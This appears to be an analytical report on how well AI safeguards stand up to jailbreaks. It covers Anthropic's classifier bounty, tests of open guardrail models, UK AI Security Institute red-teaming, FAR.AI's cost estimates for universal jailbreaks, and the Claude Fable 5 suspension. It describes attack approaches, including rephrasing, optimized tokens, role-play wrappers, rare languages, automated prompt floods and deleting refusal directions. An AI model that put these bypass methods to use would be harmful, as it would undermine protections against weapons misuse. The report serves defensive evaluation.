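Anthropic tested its first prototype with a bounty programme. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, to find a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about dangerous weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safety training. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,200 to 7,400.

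None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because an error in the surrounding software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the best-scoring answers scored well because they were long, and Sharma and colleagues think they were less useful than their scores suggest. The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai.

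The researchers then replayed a sample of the participants' messages against different combinations of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input check | 2% |
| Safety training, input check and output check | 0.5% |

Safety training added very little protection here, but this sample was unusual. Participants had written the messages to attack a system that already had safety training, and they had often changed the questions so much that even an unprotected model gave nothing harmful. The input check stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past safety training, and the output check stopped three quarters of those the input check missed.

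A later version was practical enough for a product. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using techniques kept out of the training data. The success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to less than 5% with the classifiers added. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer.

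Partial protection can help when building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten is about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes much of this protection because the same technique works at nearly every step, so Anthropic made finding one the goal of the bounty.

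#### Lower costs in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues compared a rebuilt version of the 2025 design with three newer designs. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
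| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest result is the reduction in computing. In a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed only about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. If the rebuilt design needs roughly as much computing as the original, which added 23.7%, the new system adds less than 1% to the chat model's computing. The researchers ran the system in the background, so it only recorded which exchanges it would have refused.

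The new design reduced refusals less than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the difference therefore came from factors other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds, training data or traffic. Even at 0.05%, many refusals could be mistakes. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all of them, four fifths of its refusals would still be wrong.

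Some evidence suggests that the final system is also the most robust, but it is weak. At the old design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models. Participants found four attacks on the old design that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They found one such attack on the single exchange classifier and none on the two newest systems. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

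Attacks that get past a guardrail can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had worked against the older classifiers on harmless graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

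The same study gives some direct evidence on whether layers fail together. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, at the same false-positive rate. The researchers chose the best weights using the test data, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well. A second layer that uses different information therefore seems to help more than a second model of the same type.

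### Open guardrails and unfamiliar prompts

Companies that can't build their own classifiers usually have to choose among published guardrails. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models on 100 plainly unsafe English prompts and 100 safe ones. Thirteen were dedicated guardrails, and two were versions of Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, instructed to do the same job. On average, the models missed 7% of the unsafe prompts as written, 30% when the researchers phrased them indirectly, and 44.5% when they added a single machine-optimized token. Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of all guardrail downloads from Hugging Face, missed 1%, 32% and 54% respectively.

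IBM's Granite Guardian models did much better on altered unsafe prompts, but partly because they tended to flag anything unusual. Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every unsafe prompt with typing errors but also flagged 40% to 62% of safe prompts with typing errors. It flagged every prompt placed inside a well-known role-play jailbreak, whether safe or unsafe. When the researchers revised the jailbreak but kept its logic, the model missed 55% to 98% of the unsafe prompts. It had apparently learned to detect the jailbreak's wording rather than whether the request inside it was unsafe.

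These figures are pass rates, and Bassani and Sanchez stress that getting past a guardrail does not necessarily lead to a harmful answer. The test uses 100 very explicit prompts, so it is better at revealing weaknesses than at proving that a guardrail is safe.

#### A gap that is real for some models

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten open guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that all the models generalize poorly and suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into their training data.

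Some of the gaps are also inflated because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guardrail that allows nearly everything therefore scores much better on the public set. The published totals allow an estimate of how many harmful prompts each model caught, but for the new prompts it is a range because the results for the ten harmless ones are unknown.

| Guardrail | All public prompts correct | All new prompts correct | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
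|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | About 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest guardrails got much worse at catching harm, but Llama Guard 3 8B did not. Its apparent drop of 26 points came from the smaller share of harmless prompts. Its catch rate had little room to fall, since it caught only about a fifth of the harmful public prompts. That is far below its 99% on Bassani and Sanchez's plain requests, probably because most of Young's harmful public prompts were jailbreaks.

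Leaked test data could explain the larger drops, but the new prompts were also harder to judge because they used business or research settings and avoided openly harmful language. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, meaning attempts to trick people into giving away access. Allowing this question may well be correct. Young reports strong agreement between labellers, but that doesn't establish whether a company should block such questions.

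Two guardrails sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%, and some of these answers were harmful. Young considers this a dangerous new kind of failure, but users normally don't see a guardrail's output, so the more likely result is a missing verdict. Safety then depends on whether the system blocks messages that have no verdict.

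Young also found that smaller guardrails beat larger ones from the same family, but Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust. Different thresholds may explain part of the difference. Llama Guard 3 1B caught more harmful prompts than the 8B version, but it wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless ones, compared with 3% for the 8B version. Sharma and colleagues compared sizes at a fixed false positive rate, which is a fairer test.

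### Guardrails in other languages

Most of this evidence comes from English. Llama Guard's fine-tuning data were all in English, and Inan and colleagues do not guarantee adequate performance in other languages. The comparisons by Bassani and Sanchez and by Young used only English prompts. Anthropic's method includes translated training examples, which should help with the languages those examples cover.

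Several teams have built guardrails for languages other than English. SEALGuard covers Southeast Asian languages, and PolyGuard covers 17 languages from around the world. CultureGuard translates English training examples and adapts them to other cultures. LionGuard 2 is for Singapore, where people often mix English with Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Cultural adaptation and local examples can cover insults, slang and mixed-language text that direct translation misses.

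A guardrail model must understand a text to classify it reliably. OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on translated general-knowledge questions, and at its highest reasoning setting it scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this does not directly measure how well the model classifies content, but a model that often misunderstands questions in Yoruba will probably also misclassify some requests in Yoruba, even when given a perfect policy.

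Narrow tasks may be easier to extend to more languages. Young cites OneShield, a privacy guardrail that detects personal details in 26 languages with an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 means no missed details and no false alarms. Names, addresses and account numbers are easier to recognize across languages than veiled threats.

Guardrail tests in other languages also need to include harmless messages. Granite Guardian's reaction to typing errors suggests that a strict guardrail might flag messages just because they use a rare language or code-switching. It would then block ordinary answers to speakers of those languages along with harmful ones.

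### Do guardrails have the same weaknesses?

Many published guardrails largely repeat the problems of safety training because they also learn from examples. New phrasings got past most of them in the English tests. Llama Guard's six categories leave out privacy and defamation, and its data covered the listed harms unevenly, with 89 requests about self-harm and 3,915 about criminal planning. It scored 0.842 on self-harm and 0.927 on criminal planning, though the self-harm test contained only about 22 harmful requests. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the scores, since Llama Guard scored 0.944 on controlled substances with 566 requests.

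A guardrail's task is easier than a chat model's. It only has to classify text, and its developer can adjust the threshold without making the chat model less helpful. A guardrail that checks outputs can also use the answer as evidence. A user can disguise the purpose of a request, but useful instructions have to appear in the answer in some form, and disguising them can make them less accurate. A guardrail can therefore be useful even though Ball and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee for filters much weaker than the model they protect.

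The best results came from Anthropic's classifiers, which cover a narrow set of harms and use several kinds of information. Anthropic keeps retraining them as it finds weaknesses. An open guardrail with a general list of harms and no further updates has fewer of these advantages. It is least likely to help when both it and the chat model learned about harm mainly in English. A request in Zulu may then get past both for the same reason, and the guardrail's low failure rate in English is almost no guide to its failure rate on such requests.

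## Safeguards under attack in deployed systems

An attacker who uses a commercial chat model has to get past both its safety training and its guardrails. Tests of the whole product show how well the two work together, and some also measure how much time or money a successful attack takes, which the theoretical results do not establish.

### Expert red-teaming

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has tested leading AI systems since November 2023. Its red team poses as attackers, often in partnership with the companies that make the systems, and tells them what it finds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers the first two years, in which the team found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. Anthropic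 found that two attacks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, but experts can evidently find attacks that don't make the answers worse.

The effort required to jailbreak leading systems had risen, at least for biological misuse. The institute compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the earlier one. The later one required a new jailbreak, which took the expert more than seven hours to invent. The institute links such progress to extra layers of protection, including deliberative alignment and Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the time to a first success depends partly on luck. A beginner would probably need far longer than seven hours to invent such a jailbreak, but could copy a published one quickly.

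Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended kinds of harm. The red team often found it much easier to jailbreak systems for other malicious requests. Some guardrails cover only one kind of harm, and a company can block a subject more freely if few people have innocent questions about it. Even within one category, systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Protection also varied between companies. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some very recent systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours.

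More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The competition tested AI agents and GPQA measures only one kind of ability, so the figure could differ for, say, chatbots asked about weapons. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red-team lead recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to refuse, but attributes progress in robustness to effort and investment instead.

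A chat model's greater ability can even help an attacker, who can converse with it in a rare language or a code that the model can interpret but its guardrail can't. This kind of mismatch is why Wei and colleagues call for safety-capability parity.

The UK AI Security Institute continued to break through safeguards in 2026. In February it announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. Nobody outside the company has confirmed how much the updates helped.

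The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which a chatbot refused to explain how to make a biological weapon, then answered after the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. The institute also leaves the systems in its main comparisons unnamed and keeps much of its research private, which protects the public from copycats but gives customers little help in choosing a product.

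### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, publishes results that name the companies tested. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the main models of four companies in June and July 2026 through the companies' paid developer APIs. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

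The test requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests for each. Half asked for technical details that have little innocent use, and half plainly stated a harmful aim. Each candidate jailbreak was first tested on eight requests per domain and advanced only if it succeeded on at least four. Those that advanced were tested on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, and finally on all 72. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

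| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made attacks on the two weaker systems much more successful. About 6% of the random candidates worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert ones. But the expert's candidates mostly succeeded against the same models and in the same domains as the random ones, so expertise helped exploit existing weak points but did not reveal new kinds of weakness.

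#### How the price is calculated

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the amount spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total bills of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and has to make sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what it would cost to go through the candidates in random order and stop at the first one that passes:

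cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

The imagined attacker first tests each candidate jailbreak on eight requests. If it succeeds on at least half, the attacker tries the other 95 requests in the full test of 103. If a share s of candidates pass the short test, each candidate takes 8 + 95s attempts on average, or 17.5 when s is 10%. If 2% of candidates pass both tests, the attacker has to try about 50 to find one that does. That takes about 875 attempts, which cost about $44 at five cents each.

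The redundancy factor raises the price when the successful candidates are variations on one idea. For ten equally successful candidates, the factor is 1 if they have no distinctive techniques in common and 10 if they all use the same techniques, because the attacker is then effectively looking for a single weakness. A factor of 2 raises the $44 in the example to about $88.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
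|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

On this stricter measure, breaking Gemini's safeguards no longer costs less than $300, but $307 is still a small sum. Outside biology, an attacker who skips the short test and gives every candidate the full one would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so it is more reliable than any single price.

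FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every domain tested. The full study found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model. The announcement also lists hacking as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the stricter estimate hacking is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, perhaps because many of the successful candidates were similar or only just reached 75%.

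The figure of $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on an attacker's average cost. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 work, so an attacker would need to try more than 330 on average. A lucky attacker could pay less. If exactly three in 1,000 work, the chance of a success within the first 100 candidates is 26%. Grok's result for biology has the same bound as every result for Claude and GPT, so the figure can't be used to rank them.

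#### What the leaderboard leaves out

Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the model's replies. Adaptive attacks, such as the automated technique that the UK institute announced in February, take more resources but can break stronger defences. The results for GPT-5.5 show the difference. The institute's experts made a universal jailbreak in six hours, while FAR.AI later found none. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime. Even so, a model with a clean result on the leaderboard could still fail against a skilled attacker who spends a day on it.

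The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover the attacker's tokens but not the labour of building the tools or the risk that the company selling the tokens closes the account.

The automated judge's errors probably hide some successful jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those rates applied evenly to all requests, a technique that worked 90% of the time would have a measured success rate of about 69%, below the 75% threshold. For biology, the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks in a small sample, so even a technique that always worked would have an average measured rate of only 67%. The absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is therefore weak evidence that their biology safeguards held. It is still some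 evidence, because the same method had found ten for the older Grok 4.3.

This problem matters less for the strongest systems. Human reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, slightly older models from the same two companies, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review.

Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that some jailbreaks are much more serious than others, so the results could not give a full picture of how well Gemini is protected. He added that Google tests its models extensively for severe misuse and protects them with several layers of safeguards. His first point is fair, because Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone build a weapon. They argue, however, that answers from jailbroken models lose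 less quality as models become more capable, and that differences in quality could not explain such a large gap between companies. Shah's reply does not explain why two competitors withstood attacks that Gemini did not.

That gap matters because an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can take the same request to another company's model. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge on how Boko Haram, a terrorist group in Nigeria, uses AI. The group's members had used chatbots from at least six companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

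#### Newer models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, covers models released after the leaderboard's tests. The company measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with a weapon.

| Model | Released or tested | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
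| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, but only by a factor of two to four, compared with a price gap of about fiftyfold or more on the leaderboard. The leaderboard concerns universal jailbreaks, which have to work on most requests in a domain, whereas one lucky answer counts as a success here. A success rate of only 1.4% per attempt would give an attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

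Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate was 0.3% for the most robust model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the least robust, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded, so the successes came from a skilled or persistent minority.

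### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations to use in defending computer systems. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened next.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and placed both models under export controls on 12 June, citing national security. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, effective immediately. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended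 both models for everyone.

The case for acting quickly was strong. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 shares the underlying model, so only its safeguards kept this ability from the public, and somebody had got round them within three days. It was hard to know then whether the same method would unlock more dangerous behaviour. Withdrawing the model doesn't undo the damage once an attacker has broken into a bank or a power grid.

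Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous. When it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards were set to block only as a precaution.

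Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards were sound, because they failed to block something they were set to block. The government could not have had these results when it issued the order, because Anthropic and its partners reviewed the evidence over the following two weeks.

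Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and experiments with reworded requests suggest that such a fix may not work as well against others.

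#### The safety margin and the fallback

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave room for error. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and dangerous ones normally score above 0.7. If the threshold is 0.7, a disguise that lowers scores by 0.2 could get a dangerous request past the classifier by reducing its score from 0.8 to 0.6. If the threshold is 0.4, the same disguise would let through a harmless request scoring 0.5, but the classifier would still block the dangerous one.

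On this view, the Amazon technique had reached only into the margin. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. As of 30 June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The argument holds only if disguises have a limited effect, because a jailbreak that made a dangerous request look completely harmless would pass however wide the margin was.

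A wide margin blocks many legitimate users, so Anthropic uses a fallback. When a classifier flags a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. This denies an attacker whose request is flagged the abilities that make Fable 5 dangerous, while a programmer whose harmless request triggers a false alarm still gets help. Because this is less disruptive than an outright refusal, the company can accept more false positives.

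#### Loosening the biology safeguards

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a safety margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology queries. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon substantial help that they couldn't find anywhere else. Legitimate research can look very similar to weapons development. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the microbe it protects against.

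Anthropic released Fable 5 with a broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update of 7 August cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85%. After the update, Fable 5 answered questions about symptoms and laboratory results much more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic plans to give professional biology researchers separate access.

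The 85% is the reduction in requests the system diverts. It doesn't measure what share of the remaining diversions are mistakes, or how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, but published no miss rate.

These changes also affect how to read FAR.AI's result for Fable 5. Timm and colleagues tested the system in the week of 13 July, when it still blocked almost all biology and had just received its stricter hacking classifier. They sent only harmful requests, so a system that blocked a whole subject would get a perfect score. Fable 5's clean score in biology was partly due to blocking that also refused harmless questions, and a new test would be needed to find out whether the score stayed clean after the August update.

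In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had released Fable 5 first and refined the filters afterwards.

#### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the bypass was, and neither side had an agreed way to measure that. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun to draft a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

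- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for
- ease of weaponization: how little skill and how few tries it takes to turn it into an attack
- discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain, according to Anthropic's evidence. FAR.AI's jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini would score high on breadth, since each works on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain. They would also score fairly high on discoverability, since most of their techniques came from public sources. Nobody has measured their capability gain, the part of severity that Shah's objection is mainly about.

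For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start protective measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A shared scale would help companies and governments decide more calmly. Under the first criterion, however, a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever another company releases a model that offers the same ability without protection, even though the danger to the public has not fallen.

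### Models that anyone can download

Most of these protections depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the guardrail and can remove the model's trained refusals with little computation, for example by deleting the refusal direction from its activations. The developer can't watch for suspicious use or close an account. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can fix the next version, but copies of the old one will still be in circulation.

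FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model. One attack took about 45 minutes to develop and succeeded on 99.6% of harmful requests. The leaderboard study also shows how easy such a model is to misuse, because Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write their dangerous test requests. They used open-weight models to rate those requests as well, because commercial models often refused.

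Open-weight models are only slightly less capable than the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another recent open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays near its current size, even perfect safeguards on a new closed model would delay attackers' access to similar hacking abilities by only about half a year.

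The institute still sees value in such a delay, which gives software companies time to repair vulnerabilities and governments time to prepare. For open-weight models themselves, the most promising protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that jailbreaks can extract less dangerous knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work without removing harmless abilities, but it is still unclear how precise the method can be.

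### Telling training and guardrails apart

A test of a finished product usually can't show how many attacks each safeguard stopped. Suppose 1% of attacks get through. The model might refuse half of all attacks and the guardrail catch 98% of the rest, or the model might refuse 98% and the guardrail catch half of the rest. If a customer used the model without the guardrail, 50% of attacks would succeed in the first case and 2% in the second.

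FAR.AI counts a refusal by the model and a block by a filter as the same result, because it aims to measure what an attacker can get. Timm and colleagues think that the best results come from more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible and agrees with the UK institute's observations, but those companies also improved their safety training during the same period. Fable 5's fallback makes refusals even harder to attribute, because the classifier may have diverted the request to a weaker model, which may then have refused it.

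Comparisons between open and closed models have a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with any filters the developer applies there, and runs open-weight models without any classifier. These conditions realistically match what a determined attacker would face. But if a closed model scores higher, the reason may be better safety training, a filter, or both.

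Separating the two requires running the same attacks with the guardrails on and off. Developers can do this, as Anthropic did when it replayed attacks from its bounty programme, and their system cards report results for models without guardrails. Outsiders normally can't switch off a company's filters. They also can't isolate the guardrails' effect by comparing a system card with a leaderboard, because the two use different requests and judges. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are unusual because they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. An outside team with access to both could run the same attacks on each and measure how much protection Fable 5's additional safeguards provide.
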